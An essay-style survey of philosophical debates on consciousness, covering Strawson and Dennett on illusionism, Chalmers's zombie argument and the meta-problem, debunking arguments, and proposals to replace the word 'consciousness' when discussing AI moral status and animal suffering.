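Mandik complained that philosophers define "phenomenal" only with equally obscure words. Realists often reply with a remark attributed to Louis Armstrong or Fats Waller, on being asked what jazz was: "If you got to ask, you ain't never gonna get ..." Block used the line in 1978 for people who ask what qualia are, and Strawson borrowed it from him. Strawson also recommends answering "You know what it is from your own case", perhaps with a sharp kick as an example.

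We define words using other words, so if every word needed a definition, we could never finish. Some words must get their meaning in another way. Nobody learns what red looks like from the dictionary, and Locke observed that a child who had seen only black and white would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who had never tasted a pineapple has of its taste. If felt experience is one of the most basic things we know, we should expect to have nothing more basic to define it by, so our failure to define it is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

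The jazz remark is a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of a definition that consciousness doesn't exist. Even Anthis, who thinks the word is hopelessly vague, grants that a woman who attends to her toothache and says "this" refers to something. But illusionists don't usually argue from the lack of a definition. Frankish thinks the idea of felt qualities is clear enough for us to deny that we have any. The remark also assumes that the person asking hasn't heard the music. Dennett has had headaches too, but he disagrees with Strawson about what they show.

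The fact that something is too basic to define also doesn't prove that it exists. Someone at a séance might say that a spirit's presence can't be defined and that you know it when you feel it.

### What does a pain tell you about pain?

Suppose a person with a headache can't be wrong that something is happening to her. That wouldn't settle whether she also knows what kind of thing it is. Strawson thinks she does, at least in part. When it comes to experience, he says, "the having is the knowing".

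Dennett objected to this in a letter to The New York Review of Books in April 2018. He found it strange to suppose that we could know the essential nature of something just by undergoing it. Some cancer patients, he wrote, think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs, but they know only how it seems to them, which is no substitute for medical research. He thought that Strawson, following Bertrand Russell, was taking a shaky first step towards a philosophical theory, not reporting something obvious to everyone.

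A realist will say that cancer is a poor comparison, because a tumour exists whether or not the patient feels anything, whereas a pain seems to consist of how it feels. But Strawson can't say that a pain consists only of what we feel, because he believes that experiences are brain processes. On his view, a neurological description of a headache is true of it, though having the headache doesn't reveal this. In a footnote he also allows for the view that an experience can have felt features that the person having it isn't aware of. So he claims that having an experience tells us part of its nature.

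Strawson wrote that if Dennett was right, nobody had ever really suffered. Dennett called this a misrepresentation. He said that consciousness of course exists, but that it isn't what most people think it is and doesn't exist "in the sense that Strawson insists upon". He also granted that Strawson had vividly expressed a widespread conviction.

In his reply, Strawson accepted that Dennett could consistently say that consciousness exists, given what Dennett meant by it. But he thought this meaning was wrong, because even a zombie would be conscious in that sense. Dennett had written in *Consciousness Explained* that "we're all zombies", with a footnote warning readers not to quote this out of context. Strawson mentioned the warning and quoted other passages to show that Dennett meant the claim.

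Anthis takes the exchange as evidence that the two were talking past each other, since both acknowledged that they were using different definitions. That is only partly right, because they also disagreed about what people have. This is roughly where they stand on what a person in pain might say:

| "When I am in pain…" | Strawson | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| "something is happening to me that I badly want to stop." | Agrees | Agrees |
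| "I know what its felt quality is just by having it." | Agrees | Disagrees |
| "I know everything about what is going on in me." | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| "it is something over and above the physical." | Disagrees | Disagrees |

We can hardly doubt the first row, and both sides accept it. Strawson says the second row is just as certain, but he hasn't shown that it follows from the first. Someone can be certain that something dreadful is happening to her but unsure whether philosophers have described it correctly. The two sides would still disagree about the second row even if they stopped using the word "consciousness".

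### Mistakes about one's own experience

People sometimes misjudge their own experience. Most of us would say we see the whole scene in colour and detail, right out to the edges. Frankish suggests staring at one point while a friend holds things up at the edge of your view. You will find it hard to say what they are, or even what colour. Only a small area in the centre is sharp, but we don't realise this because our eyes keep darting around and picking up detail.

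Dennett's argument from change blindness, the failure to notice changes between flickering pictures, concerns mistakes about one's own experience. In Frankish's version, a car on a screen turns from red to green and the viewer doesn't notice at first. If her felt colour changed at once, she was wrong about her own qualia. Frankish adds that if it stayed red until she noticed, then noticing the change came before the change in felt colour, whereas realists usually think we notice colours because of their felt qualities.

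In his everyday example, you can't find a jar of pickles in the fridge, then you look again and see it on the middle shelf. He asks what your experience of that shelf was like the first time you looked. If it included the jar, it is odd that you missed it. If your brain made up some other item in its place, it is hard to see why. If there was a blank, you would surely have noticed it.

A realist has answers to both cases. To notice that the car has changed colour, a person has to compare it with how she remembers it. If someone asked her what colour it was now, she might correctly say green, in which case she was right about her present experience and had only failed to make the comparison. In the fridge case, you may have experienced a row of jars without recognising one of them as the pickles. Frankish doesn't consider this possibility.

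These cases still count against anyone who says that we know everything about our experiences just by having them. To keep his slogan about having and knowing, Strawson needs to limit it as his footnote does. But the cases don't show that we have no felt experiences. Searle pointed out that such results surprise us only because we already take ourselves to be conscious, and he found nothing in them to show that a pinch doesn't hurt. Balog adds that research on the unreliability of introspection raises reasonable doubts about our motives or the edges of our vision, but not about an experience we are attending to right now.

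It is hard to describe a case in which someone attends carefully to a present experience and is wrong about how it feels. The best candidates involve a hasty judgement that the person corrects a moment later, as when a student mistook the touch of an icicle for the cut of a razor. The philosopher Amber Ross uses this to argue against realists. As Frankish reports her argument, real things don't depend on what we believe about them. If beliefs about how an experience feels can never be false, this suggests that the beliefs determine how it feels, as an author determines what happens in a novel, and that felt qualities are a kind of fiction.

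A realist can answer that beliefs and feelings might go together for the opposite reason. If Balog is right, a belief about a present pain contains the pain, so it can't be false, and the pain would have been there without the belief. The belief's guaranteed truth doesn't make the pain a fiction, since a thought about one's own thinking is also guaranteed to be true, and nobody concludes from this that there are no thoughts. But Balog still has to show that the belief contains a felt pain, and not only the reactions that Frankish calls pain.

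## Does the hard problem dissolve?

Someone can be certain that her headache hurts and still expect neuroscientists to explain why it does. Chalmers, who gave the hard problem its name, thinks that no description of her brain could explain why it hurts. Some of his opponents think the hard problem will dissolve, meaning that we will find out there was nothing to answer. They believe this happened to an old puzzle about life.

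### The zombie argument

Chalmers says that physicists describe how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes, and that we can work out from such descriptions what larger things do. His example in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* is the gene, which is roughly whatever encodes inherited traits and passes them on. Anyone who understood the word and knew what DNA does could work out that DNA contains genes, and would have nothing left to explain. He argues that feelings are different because being painful isn't by definition doing a certain job, so even if we knew everything the brain does when someone has a headache, we could still ask why it hurts.

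Philosophers illustrate this with zombies. Unlike the ones in films, these zombies are exact physical duplicates of people, except that they have no experience. If you have a headache, your zombie twin groans and takes an aspirin as you do. Its brain scan looks like yours, and it tells the doctor how much its head hurts, but there is nothing it is like to be it. Hardly anyone believes that there are zombies. What matters is whether the idea makes sense, as the idea of a flying pig does and the idea of a married bachelor doesn't. The argument goes:

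1. People have felt experiences.
2. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any.
3. If we can conceive of such a world without contradiction, it is possible.
4. So the physical facts about our world don't guarantee that anyone has felt experiences.
5. If physicalism were true, they would guarantee it.
6. So physicalism is false.

Chalmers uses "possible" in a very wide sense. The laws of nature may rule out zombies, just as they rule out travelling faster than light. He means that God could have made all the same particles and left out experience, so God had to do extra work to add it. By contrast, not even God could put all the same molecules in the same places and leave out water.

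Opponents reject different steps:

| Step | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People have felt experiences | Frankish and other illusionists | We only seem to have them, so a zombie would lack nothing that we have |
| We can conceive of a zombie world | Dennett | People who think they can haven't imagined everything that a duplicate would do |
| If we can conceive of it, it is possible | Papineau, Balog and Patricia Churchland | What we can conceive depends on how we think, so it may not be a guide to what is possible |

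Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, thinks the third step begs the question. She borrows an example from Francis Crick in which someone claims to imagine a world where gases don't get hot, even though their molecules are moving very fast. Nobody would take this as evidence that heat is something more than moving molecules.

A defender can answer that the person has really imagined fast molecules that don't *feel* hot to anyone, which is possible. Kripke pointed out in the 1970s that we can't say the same about pain, because nothing can be a pain without feeling like one. This answer explains why the gas example misleads us, but it doesn't show that we should trust our imagination about pain.

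Churchland also accuses her opponents of arguing from ignorance. Before 1953, many biologists thought inheritance was a harder problem than protein folding, and that they would have to solve protein folding first. Then the discovery of DNA's structure revealed the basic mechanism of inheritance, while protein folding was still unsolved when she wrote. If experts misjudged which of those problems was harder, we should be cautious about declaring consciousness uniquely hard to explain when neuroscience is so young.

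Chalmers replies that he isn't arguing from ignorance. His claim is that finding a mechanism tells us only how something performs a function, not that nobody knows which mechanism produces experience. This is a fair reply to the charge as she states it. But nobody who claims to conceive of a zombie has every detail of a brain in mind. Someone in 1800 might likewise have thought they could conceive of a dead body that matched a living one particle for particle.

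### Life, light and cuteness

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) compares consciousness with life. He imagines a vitalist, someone who thinks living things need more than physics and chemistry, talking to molecular biologists. The vitalist grants that they may explain growth, reproduction, metabolism and self-repair, perhaps after another century of work, but he calls these the easy problems of life. He says the hard problem is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. Most people would now say he is confused, and that once biologists have explained what living things do, they have explained life.

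Churchland's high school biology teacher was a vitalist who said he couldn't imagine how living things could come from dead molecules. She also says that seventeenth-century scholars were convinced light couldn't be physical, though it turned out to be electromagnetic radiation. She thinks we slip too easily into believing that a problem must be very hard "if my big, wonderful brain can't envisage the solution".

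Paul Churchland developed the comparison with light in more detail by inventing an opponent who thinks physicists can't explain "luminescence". As Chalmers describes it, the opponent's arguments match well-known arguments about consciousness. One is based on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour, and who seems to learn something when she first sees one. In the opponent's version, Mary is blind and seems to miss something about light. The opponent also claims to conceive of a universe that has all the same electromagnetic waves as ours but is completely dark.

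Dennett compares Chalmers's view that experience is a basic feature of the universe, like mass and charge, to a silly view called "cutism". Some things are plainly cute, and it is hard to say why, so the cutist concludes that cuteness is a basic feature too. When we object that cuteness is a matter of how cute things look and behave, the cutist replies that he can imagine someone who behaved exactly as if she were cute but wasn't. Dennett thinks adding experience to physics is no better. Physicists accept mass and charge because of independent evidence, and he asks what evidence, apart from a belief in experience, leads Chalmers to accept experience as basic.

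Chalmers replies that in all these cases, apart from our own experiences, only functions ever needed explaining. Vitalists asked how a merely physical thing could reproduce or adapt to its surroundings, not why reproducing and adapting are accompanied by life. Dennett had to imagine someone who asked the second question, and Chalmers says this is no accident. He thinks that any temptation to say physicists have left something out of light or heat comes from what it is like to see, or to feel warmth. A universe with all the same waves could be dark only if nobody in it had the experience of seeing. Cuteness leaves nothing to explain beyond people's looks and habits and the fact that others find them cute. As for evidence, Chalmers says that experience is what he wants to explain, not something he introduced to explain something else.

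He seems right that the puzzle about life was a question about functions. Churchland's teacher was asking how molecules could do what living things do, and biologists have largely answered that. He also seems right that physics explains light but leaves out what it is like to see. So the comparisons don't show that the hard problem will disappear as vitalism did, though neuroscientists such as Fleming still compare consciousness with life.

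But Chalmers's reply assumes that experience is more than functions, which Dennett denies. Dennett lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, including sinking feelings he can't name, his inability to keep more than a few things in mind, and tears at the memory of a death. He thinks these are all functions or dispositions, and that without them there would be nothing left to wonder about. Chalmers finds the list strangely incomplete because it leaves out the emotion itself and the visual field. He also argues that even if experience couldn't exist without functions, it might be more than functions. Similarly, perhaps nothing of interest remains of a colour without its hue, but colours also have brightness.

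Chalmers and Dennett are each reporting what they find when they look inward, a kind of debate Anthis calls "intuition jousting". Chalmers concedes that his arguments take consciousness for granted, but he thinks he is entitled to assume it because most people in informal surveys, even at Dennett's own university, said that something more than functions needed explaining. Díaz's studies, in which few people saw a hard problem about pain, make that entitlement less certain. Surveys can show which side has the burden of proof, but not which side is right.

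### One thing, two ways of thinking about it

A physicalist who believes in felt experience can agree with Chalmers that we will always be able to ask why a brain process hurts, and can explain why the question stays open. She can appeal to the phenomenal concept strategy, which holds that a pain is a brain process we can think of in two ways. This lets us imagine the process without the pain, just as a commuter who doesn't know that the woman on his bus is the one named in his newspaper can imagine two women meeting for coffee.

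This directly challenges the zombie argument. If the strategy is right, we could conceive of zombies even if physicalism were true, so our ability to conceive of them is not evidence against physicalism.

Physicalists of this kind still need a reason to think that the pain and the brain process are one thing. In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?* (1995), Patricia Churchland uses an example from a microwave cookbook to explain how scientists reach such conclusions. According to the cookbook, microwaves make the water molecules in food move faster and rub together, and the friction causes heat. The mistake is to treat heat as an effect of the molecules' motion. Physicists say that heat is that motion, because this makes their account of burning, sunlight and conduction much simpler. Churchland expects scientists to conclude, for the same kind of reason, that awareness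 is a pattern of activity in neurons.

Chalmers objects that scientists in other fields have to justify their claims of identity. Someone who understood the word "water" and knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O. But nobody could work out in this way that a certain firing of neurons is a pain, so the physicalist has to add the identity as a basic fact. He thinks this amounts to adding a new law of nature. Papineau answers that identities don't need explaining. It makes sense to ask how we know that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, but it would be odd to ask why he is. Chalmers thinks we could at least derive the identity of Twain and Clemens from the physical facts.

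Chalmers has another argument, which he aims at every version of the strategy. Each version explains our puzzlement by some special feature of the way we think about experience. He asks whether we can conceive of zombies that lack the feature:

- If we can, then the feature is as hard to explain physically as experience was.
- If we can't, then zombies have the feature too. But zombies know nothing about what pain feels like, so the feature can't explain what we know.

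Murillo-Lara argues in *Leaving the Dream Behind* (2023) that the second part is wrong about why zombies can't be in our position. A physicalist might say that zombies think exactly as we do and fail to know about pain only because they have no pains to know about. If so, the way we think still explains why we are puzzled, and zombies would be puzzled for the same reason. This answer seems good, but it leaves the physicalist with an identity she cannot derive.

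Papineau disagrees with some of his allies about where the puzzlement comes from. Having two ways of thinking about something doesn't usually cause lasting puzzlement, since nobody who learns that Twain was Clemens goes on feeling that they must be two men. In his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he says that the gap between the two ways of thinking was always an implausible explanation of our intuitions about consciousness. In his 2002 book, he suggested another source. When we think about pain from the inside, we often call up a faint version of it, as people do when they wince at a memory. Thinking about neurons has no such effect, so we feel that neurons leave out the pain. This is a mistake, because a thought doesn't have to resemble what it is about, just as a thought about fire doesn't have to be hot.

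### Why do people think there is a hard problem?

Papineau was replying to *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018), which asked both sides to explain their puzzlement before arguing about whether it was justified. The paper defined the meta-problem as the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. This includes explaining why people say that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat, or that someone else's red might look like their green. Saying these things is behaviour, so if physical processes explain all behaviour, they explain this too. The meta-problem is therefore one of the easy problems.

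Everyone, dualist or illusionist, has to explain why they and their opponents say what they do about consciousness. The illusion problem is the version of this task for people who have already decided that felt qualities are an illusion.

In 1968, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared introspection to a stage illusion. A showman can make a woman look headless by putting a black cloth over her head in front of a black curtain. The audience doesn't see a head and concludes that she doesn't have one. Similarly, when we look inward, we don't see that our experiences are physical, and we conclude that they aren't. This seems a plausible account of why people find dualism natural, but it doesn't explain why we ascribe vivid qualities to experience rather than merely fail to notice something about it.

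*From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* traces the puzzle to a particular way the brain processes sensory input. It claims that any creature whose brain processed input this way would be puzzled about consciousness, even in a purely physical world. If that is true, our puzzlement is not evidence that our own world is more than physical.

The piece is meant to dissolve the hard problem as well as to explain why we believe in it. Chalmers thinks that explaining the belief is not enough to dissolve the problem, and that only strong illusionists can do so. Weak illusionists deny only that experience is private, intrinsic or non-physical, and Chalmers points out that the hard problem doesn't depend on any of those features. It needs only the fact that there is something it is like to be us, because we can then ask why that is so. Physicalists who use the phenomenal concept strategy would say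 they have shown why this question seems to need an answer when it doesn't, but they can't answer it the way a biologist answers a question about genes.

In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White doubts that work on the meta-problem will help much. Each of the main positions can explain why people report a hard problem, and White argues that we can't tell which explanation is correct without already assuming one of the positions. White has a point, because a detailed account of the brain processes behind the reports would probably be compatible with every position. But it might fit some positions less easily than others. Someone who thinks that experience plays no part in producing the reports has to explain why they are nevertheless true.

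### Right only by luck?

Illusionists have turned this difficulty into a debunking argument, which starts from how people came to hold a belief and concludes that they shouldn't trust it. Suppose a man looks at a stopped clock and concludes that it is ten past four. He may be right, but only by luck, since he would have thought so whatever the time was. Once he learns that the clock has stopped, he should no longer rely on it.

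Chalmers states the argument about consciousness roughly like this:

1. We can explain our beliefs about consciousness without assuming that consciousness exists.
2. If so, we would have the beliefs whether or not they were true, and they are right only by luck.
3. We shouldn't trust a belief that is right only by luck.
4. So we shouldn't trust our beliefs about consciousness.

People have argued in the same way that because evolution explains our moral beliefs, we have no reason to think there are moral truths. The argument about consciousness doesn't show that consciousness doesn't exist, since a belief can be true even if we have no reason to hold it. But if we had no reason to believe in felt experience, illusionism would be the natural view to take.

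The first step is a prediction that someone will explain why people believe what they do about consciousness, which nobody has yet done in detail. Chalmers is willing to accept that someone will explain what we *say* about it, and offers three replies that don't depend on that explanation failing.

One reply is that the beliefs themselves contain experience. Your zombie twin says "I'm in pain" just as you do, but on this view it doesn't have the same belief, because your belief about your pain is partly made of the pain. Explaining your words would then not explain your belief. This is close to Balog's claim about attention and anger, and illusionists reject it for the same reasons. It also doesn't entirely remove the worry, because your twin is just as confident as you are and gives the same reasons.

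Another reply is that our direct awareness of experience justifies our belief that we have it, however that belief came about. If you are directly aware of a pain, it doesn't matter that you would have said the same words without it. But illusionists think this awareness is part of the illusion, so a realist who uses this reply is back to claiming that she can't be wrong about her own pain.

The third reply seems the best. Chalmers points out that we can, in one sense, explain people's beliefs about tables without assuming that tables exist. A neuroscientist could describe the brain events that make someone believe there is a table in front of her, and the same events could have occurred in a hallucination. A physicist could describe the whole scene and mention only particles. We still believe in tables, because the table causes the belief and the particles make up the table. We would have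 reason to doubt that tables exist only if they were neither the cause of our beliefs nor part of the cause.

A physicalist who thinks pain is a brain process can easily give this reply, because on her view the explanation includes the pain under another name. Dualists who think feelings have no effects can't give it, so the debunking argument is strongest against them.

The first two replies don't address a related argument, because it is about what we are inclined to say, not what we believe. If we can explain, without mentioning consciousness, why people say they are conscious, it looks like a coincidence that what they say is true. A dualist can say that laws of nature link brain processes to the right experiences, but then it seems lucky that we have those laws. Under different laws, a man with his hand on a hot stove might scream, pull it away and complain of the pain while feeling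 intense pleasure.

Chalmers admits to some discomfort about this. He thinks the most promising answer is that experience itself carries out the processes that lead us to talk about it. An engineer can explain how a valve controls the flow of water without mentioning that it is made of brass, although it is the brass that controls the flow. But a plastic valve would work as well, and it still seems lucky that experience carries out these processes in us and not something else. Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed that only experience could carry them out. That would remove the coincidence, but it would also mean that nothing without experience could behave as we do for the same reasons, so people who accept it may find it harder to argue from zombies.

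In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) questions Chalmers's formulation of the problem, offers another, and considers illusionism as one possible response. Chalmers replied to his commentators the same year and devoted a separate article, *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness*, to the subject.

Frankish (2019) thinks realists now face a worse problem than the hard problem. If we could explain all our intuitions about consciousness without mentioning it, he asks, what could justify our continued confidence that it exists? He calls this the *hard meta-problem*. He thinks any answer would have to posit something like a non-physical soul or a mysterious inner subjectivity, and that it is much simpler to accept that nothing remains to be explained. But a physicalist can answer him without either. If pains are among the brain processes that explain our intuitions, she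 can be confident that they exist for the same reason she is confident that tables do.

Chalmers also gives a blunter reply, which philosophers call Moorean after G. E. Moore. Moore held that he was more certain that he had hands than he could be of any sceptic's argument that he might not. Likewise, Chalmers holds that people obviously have felt experiences, so any argument that they don't must be flawed. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that the reply fails because its defenders can't show that this premise has the support it needs. Moore's approach is reasonable in general, since we often reject a clever argument because its conclusion is absurd, but it is less useful against a debunking argument. The man who read the stopped clock may have found it obvious that it was ten past four, and we need to know whether he would have found it obvious even if it had been some other time.

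### The problem in 2026

Some recent authors treat the hard problem as real and think solving it requires changing more than physics. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, use zombies to argue that experience is an unexplained addition to everything an outside observer could record. Chalmers had compared his own proposal to that of James Clerk Maxwell, who added electromagnetic properties to those in Newton's physics. DeBrota and List suspect that adding new properties to the objective world won't help, because experience exists only from someone's point of view.

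They suggest instead that some facts are irreducibly first-personal. When List looks at his screen, it is a fact for everyone that Christian List is seeing a beige screen. But from his perspective there is also the fact "I am seeing a beige screen", which isn't a fact for you if you are looking at something else. If there are such facts, it is hard to say that a single objective world contains all the facts. They consider several responses, including that facts might hold only relative to a subject, or that there might be many subjective worlds.

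Most philosophers think that the two sentences about the screen describe one fact in different words. This seems right of other sentences that depend on who is speaking. If I say "It's raining here" and you say "It isn't raining here", the weather in each place accounts for both sentences, without any special facts about *here*. A zombie at List's desk would also say "I am seeing a beige screen", so the word "I" isn't enough to show that there is an extra fact. To show that there is one, DeBrota and List rely on the intuition that zombies make sense, which their opponents dispute.

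Other researchers set the hard problem aside. *From cacophony to hierarchy* separates it from the "mapping problem" of finding out which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. Astronomers could predict eclipses long before anyone knew what kept the planets in their orbits, and researchers might similarly learn which brain processes accompany pain without knowing why they do. The paper assumes only that such a pattern exists and that we can discover it. Its estimates of the chance that current AI language models are conscious range from less than 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending partly on the weight given to each theory of which features matter.

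In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) calls the hard problem a distraction and wants researchers to ask instead what happens after something reaches consciousness. He expected that answering this question would explain why people are convinced that there is a hard problem, and that the problem would then dissolve. Solving the mapping problem gives no similar reason to expect this. Chalmers could accept a complete list of which brain processes go with which experiences as readily as a physicalist could, since he believes that basic laws connect the two and would read the list as a record of those laws.

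## If the word went, what would replace it, and what would happen to ethics?

A complete list matching brain processes to experiences would need one column for the processes and one for the experiences. Some eliminativists would keep only the brain column. They think it would contain everything we need to know about other creatures, including what we need to decide how to treat them.

### Describing what a thing does

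Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, defends this approach in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014). He thinks that "conscious" and "unconscious" describe minds badly, and that we should say what a system is and what it can do, though he doesn't deny that people have experiences. He compares a human being and an insect to a racing car and a toy car, which differ enormously but share some features. In people, he would replace "conscious" with something like "globally available", meaning that information has reached the parts of the brain that handle speech, memory and deliberate action.

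"Do insects feel pain?" would then need a different kind of answer. A 2014 review by Sneddon and colleagues lists the signs of pain in different kinds of animal in a table, and treats them as evidence of an experience that might or might not be there. Tomasik, discussing the review, thinks the signs are part of what we mean by "pain", so the table is already part of the answer. He accepts that we can still be unsure about an insect, because the processing inside it matters most and is hard to inspect.

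To answer the worry that people who think this way will stop caring, Tomasik describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Signals of harm spread through its brain, its fear system releases stress hormones, and it looks for a way to escape. He says this description moves him almost as much as picturing the fish's agony. But the description also mentions memories of "a terrible experience", so it isn't purely physical. A realist will suspect that those words move him more than the physical details do.

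Since 2015 Tomasik has leaned towards dropping the word "consciousness" because it causes so much confusion. But he worries that if we describe animals only as physical systems, we might come to value brains for being intricate or interesting, which has little to do with ethics. He therefore wants to combine the physical description with the ordinary habit of imagining ourselves in another creature's place.

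His view has also widened his concern so far that he thinks even plants and bacteria matter a little. That doesn't follow from the physical description alone, and he accepts that how much we care about simple processes is up to us. Anthis also leaves something to choice, because he separates what a thing can do from which abilities we choose to call conscious. He thinks his argument undermines moral realism too, so he presumably wouldn't expect moral facts to settle the choice.

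### Looking for other words

A more organised search for replacements concerns AI. The philosopher Herman Cappelen (2026), in *After "Consciousness"*, proposes that we set the word aside when we discuss AI and see what we say instead. He gives four reasons, and thinks that finding any one of them somewhat plausible is enough to make the experiment worthwhile:

- The concept may be defective.
- Illusionism may be true.
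- Research on particular brain mechanisms is valuable whether or not it is "really" about consciousness.
- We can investigate the questions that matter about AI without settling what "consciousness" refers to. His examples are "Can it deceive?", "Can it suffer?" and "Should we trust it?"

The example of suffering doesn't help him. A realist thinks that whether something can suffer is a question about consciousness, so she won't agree that we can answer it separately.

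Cappelen suggests that, instead of "consciousness", researchers could use the terms of their own theories, familiar words such as "intention" and "goal", or concepts designed for AI. They could also borrow from Buddhist, Confucian and other traditions, though he warns that a word such as "soul" might lead to the same mistakes.

The Berggruen Institute's *After 'Consciousness'* summarises a workshop in Hong Kong in January 2026 where philosophers tried out replacements for the word. Frankish proposed "reactivity pattern" for the whole set of responses that a stimulus sets off across the brain at a given moment, and "reactivity schema" for a simplified model the brain uses to keep track of them. We could then ask how rich a system's responses are and whether it monitors them, and lawmakers could base the system's level of protection on the answers.

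Edouard Machery, who ran the robot studies with Sytsma, proposed "caring" as a replacement. He thinks people call something conscious mainly to mark it as deserving moral concern. He says an organism cares if it monitors the things relevant to it, approaches or avoids them, and adjusts its behaviour when it succeeds or fails. He thinks language models may care in a very limited way. But the definition may be too broad. A robot vacuum cleaner monitors its battery, returns to its charger and tries another route if a chair is in the way, but few people would say it cares.

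Simon Goldstein argued that a being can have welfare without being conscious. If one of your desires comes true while you are in dreamless sleep, your life has gone better even though you felt nothing. But you are conscious at other times, so this example doesn't show that life could go well or badly for something that is never conscious. Goldstein would base the moral status of AI on whether cooperating with it solves shared problems and whether it does things like keep promises. He admits that this might leave out animals.

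Cappelen himself asks how to tell whether proposals like these replace the word or change the subject. The doctors who stopped saying "consumption" were clearly still talking about the same disease. But someone who asks whether a chatbot feels anything, and is told only how information moves through it, can fairly complain that her question wasn't answered. The new vocabulary will satisfy her only if she already agrees that there was nothing more to ask. Boris Babic, another speaker, warned against repeating the old debates in new terms.

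Cappelen and John Hawthorne are editing a special issue of *Inquiry*, and their call for papers, *After "Consciousness"* (2026), leaves open whether the word must go. They invited authors to consider whether to abandon it in discussions of AI, restrict its use or simply expect less of it.

### Conscious as alive

Fleming expects the word to survive but to mean something different. He was responding to Seth, Block and Tononi's *Nature* article about silicon-based AI. According to Fleming, they concluded that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious and should not be treated as if it were. They gave three kinds of argument:

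- Intelligence is different from consciousness.
- Carrying out the right computations may not be enough for consciousness.
- Some theories imply that consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He allows that conscious AI would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

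Fleming objects to the authors' broad definition of intelligence. He also argues, with Nick Shea, that many mental abilities, such as planning and imagination, might turn out to depend on biological details, so it is arbitrary to single out consciousness. If scientists identified the crucial biological feature, engineers might one day copy it. He agrees with the authors that fluent language tempts us to see minds where there are none, which is why people wonder about chatbots but not AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

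Fleming compares consciousness with life, as Dennett and Veit do. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital spark but kept the word "alive", and he expects "conscious" to change in the same way. Even if Chalmers is right that the two cases differ, Fleming could still be right about the word's future, since people can change how they classify things without explaining them.

The comparison also shows when we might still need a yes or no. Biologists can leave open whether a virus is alive because little depends on it, but surgeons have to settle whether a donor is alive before they remove her heart, so doctors have agreed on tests for death. Legislators deciding whether a law against cruelty covers lobsters may also need a sharp line, even if there isn't one in nature.

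Fleming doubts that we will settle moral status by sorting things into "conscious" and "not conscious". This seems right, if only because we would still have to decide how much each conscious thing's interests should count. Seth, Block and Tononi worry that if people treat AI as conscious, they will care less about humans and other animals. Fleming suggests that we might instead come to accept that machines have everything we associate with a conscious mind but still lack moral status. Perhaps moral status depends on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep their bodies in balance.

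If so, he and the authors he criticises could agree that today's AI has no moral status, though for different reasons. But biological need doesn't seem to be the right basis for moral status. Bacteria are frail and have needs, yet most people don't think it is wrong to kill them. If a machine had all the mental life of a grieving person, including a desperate wish for the grief to end, it would be strange to ignore the wish because the machine didn't need to eat.

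### If nothing feels bad, why relieve pain?

Strawson thinks that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered. His objection matters more than any of the difficulties about vocabulary, and a careful version of it goes like this:

1. Suffering matters only because of how it feels.
2. If illusionism is true, nothing has a felt quality.
3. So if illusionism is true, suffering doesn't matter.

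This conclusion would be horrible, but that doesn't make illusionism false, any more than a patient's dread of a diagnosis makes the diagnosis wrong. Frankish accepts that we should be cautious about promoting ethically troubling views, especially since we might be wrong about them. Strawson could also reverse the argument and say that we know suffering matters, so illusionism must be false. That argument starts from something nearly everyone believes for good reason, so it isn't wishful thinking. But it still needs the first step, which illusionists can reject.

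Kammerer, an illusionist himself, thinks his side must say more than that. In his 2019 paper *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, he asks illusionists whether they accept a link between felt experience and value and, if so, which of their moral beliefs they will have to revise. He imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night in the worst possible pain and can't move or speak for an hour. Piotr then falls asleep again, and by morning he has forgotten everything and the pain has had no lasting effect on him. His hour of pain still seems terrible because of how it feels.

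Kammerer then imagines Piotr's zombie twin, who is in the same brain state and wants it to stop just as much, but feels nothing. If Piotr's pain is bad because of how it feels, it would be an "amazing coincidence" if the twin's state were exactly as bad for other reasons. Illusionists think we are all like the twin. So illusionists who accept that pain is bad because of how it feels may have to conclude that our pains are less bad than we thought.

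Frankish replies that when we imagine Piotr's pain, we remember our own worst pain, suppose that Piotr has something similar, and add the thought that it is more than a reaction. If illusionism is true, the pain we remembered was a very complicated reaction, and the twin has exactly the same one. The twin seems better off only because we imagine him from a short list of functions instead of a memory of being in agony.

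Frankish also considers the reverse case, in which Piotr has only the feeling of pain. Piotr isn't tense, his heart isn't racing, he can think calmly about other things, he doesn't want relief, and he doesn't even believe he is in pain. Frankish can't really imagine this, but he doesn't find it intuitively worse than having all the reactions without the feeling. Cases of pain asymbolia seem to support him, since the distress these patients have lost appears to be much of what makes pain bad.

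A dualist could answer that these people have lost an unpleasant feeling as well as a reaction. A physicalist realist can agree with Frankish that the twin is as badly off as Piotr, because she thinks anything with Piotr's brain state has his pain. She and Frankish agree about how bad pain is and which brain process is bad, and disagree only about whether that process has a felt quality.

### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

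*Ethics without sentience* (Kammerer, 2022) also argues that most physicalists, including realists, should stop treating sentience as a "magic bullet", a single property that decides which creatures matter. By "sentience", Kammerer means the capacity to have felt experiences. Many people give it this role in ethics, though they disagree about what it is and who has it. He compares this to the way people agreed that they should obey the will of God while disagreeing about what God wanted.

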